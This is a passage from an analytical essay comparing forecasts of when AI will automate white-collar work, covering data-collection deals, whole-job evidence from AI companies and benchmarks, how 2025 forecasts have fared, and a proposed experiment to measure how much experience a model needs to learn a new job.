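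Either kind of deal could still fail for lack of trust. The company has to believe that the developer will keep the agreement, and the employees have to go along with training their replacements. Meta found it hard to get that cooperation even from its own staff. Forethought expects competition to weaken resistance once one firm in an industry has adopted AI. Competition should have that effect among logistics firms, but less so in a hospital or a tax office, which can't lose its customers to a faster rival.

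After the recording, someone also has to turn thousands of raw clicks into meaningful steps, as the researchers did for the freelancers, and separate work from private matters in company archives. Forethought argues that an efficient learner could cope with messy data, as people do. But the privacy problem would remain, because such a learner would also learn the salaries and medical details in the records.

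If Reed is right, the owners of good records have more bargaining power than they realise. He cites Ukraine as a data holder that already uses this power, and thinks Europe could do the same with its industrial and scientific records. If Forethought is right, that power won't last, because a developer whose model needs only three years of experience can get it from whichever firm asks for the least in return.

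### What whole-job evidence is there?

The best measurements of real work in late 2026 come from the AI companies. According to Patel's November essay, the evaluation group METR spent three months inside Anthropic and concluded that Anthropic's progress on well-scoped tasks was twice as fast as a year earlier, mostly because of AI. Anthropic reported that Claude led more than 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1 per cent in February.

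Google DeepMind gave a more cautious account in October, reporting no significant speed-up in its own AI progress. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88 per cent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026).

The two percentages measure different things, so they don't show that one company is ahead. In both cases, people still led or guided most of the work. This is striking because programming has more public data and better automatic graders than any other skilled job, and these companies have strong reasons to let AI do as much of it as it can. If AI lacked only data about how the work gets done, AI companies should be the first employers to stop needing people. However, some of the 88 per cent may reflect company rules that require a person to take part, and any figure can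 soon be out of date when a share rises from 1 to 26 per cent in six months.

For other occupations, the obvious benchmarks are OpenAI's GDPval, in which professionals compare AI output with human work on set assignments, and the Remote Labor Index, in which agents attempt complete freelance projects. Both are closer to paid work than an exam is. But in both, somebody has already written down what the client wants, and neither measures whether an agent would be better at the job in its sixth month than in its first. Very high scores on both could therefore leave Patel's objection unanswered.

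### How the 2025 forecasts have fared

In April 2025, two of Mechanize's founders were among the field's more cautious forecasters. Ege Erdil told Patel that he expected a drop-in remote worker able to do "literally everything" around 2045, and Tamay Besiroglu expected it about five years sooner. They reasoned that AI had gained one major new ability roughly every three years, each time after about a thousandfold increase in computing. Only three or four more tenfold increases seemed affordable, which at the old rate would be enough for one more major ability, and they thought a remote worker needed several.

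Some of what they observed then is out of date. Erdil said he had never seen a reasoning model produce even a slightly interesting mathematical idea, and he thought it remarkable that models with so much knowledge never connected one field with another. By November 2026, Patel said AI was making such connections on a large scale and producing hundreds of important mathematical results that way. Their narrower point, that models are poor at inventing new concepts, has held up better.

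Besiroglu also said he would change his mind if a model could download an unfamiliar game from the online shop Steam and play it to the end. Erdil, who now works at Google DeepMind, expects AI to beat any game on Steam by next year, according to *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). Erdil's median date for full automation has moved forward to 2040. That is a modest change given how much has happened since his earlier forecast, but it is larger if "full automation" now includes physical work, which the earlier forecast did not.

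Erdil puts the probability of a software-only explosion within three years at 10 to 20 per cent. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, puts it above 50 per cent. Most of the difference between their forecasts comes from this question, and a single year's progress in programming or mathematics isn't enough to answer it.

The part of Douglas's forecast that can be checked has held up well. In May 2025, he expected that within a year agents would do close to a day of a junior engineer's work. By March 2026, Redwood Research estimated that public models could do some easily checked software tasks that would take a person months. But data and graders are plentiful for software, so this supports his view of what happens when a model has the right data. It is little evidence of how easily developers can get such data for other kinds of work.

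### What would tell the positions apart

General progress won't settle the argument, because all four positions predict it. More useful evidence would come from how models acquire the next skill.

| Position | Forecast | What would favour it |
|---|---|---|
| Douglas and Bricken | White-collar work automated by 2027 or 2030 | A developer collects data for an ordinary office job, trains a model with existing methods, and employers stop hiring for the job |
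| Patel, in 2025 | Even odds of human-level learning on the job by 2032 | Developers still have to train models separately for each program and profession, and agents are no better after six months with a company than after one |
| Reed | No date; one field at a time, as AI enters the economy | Test scores rise everywhere, but real performance improves mainly in fields where a developer has many customers |
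| Forethought | Most work in competitive industries within a year of a software intelligence explosion | A method developed on code and mathematics lets a model learn an unfamiliar job from about as much experience as a person needs |

The last of these would be the most informative, and a developer could test it without waiting for an explosion. The developer could choose a job missing from its training data, record ten people doing it for four months, and see whether a model trained on the recordings could do the job. Ten people would supply a little over three years of experience, about what a new employee might need. If the model failed, the developer could double the number of people and try again. This would give a value of k for each new method. All these forecasts depend on k, and nobody has published a value for it.
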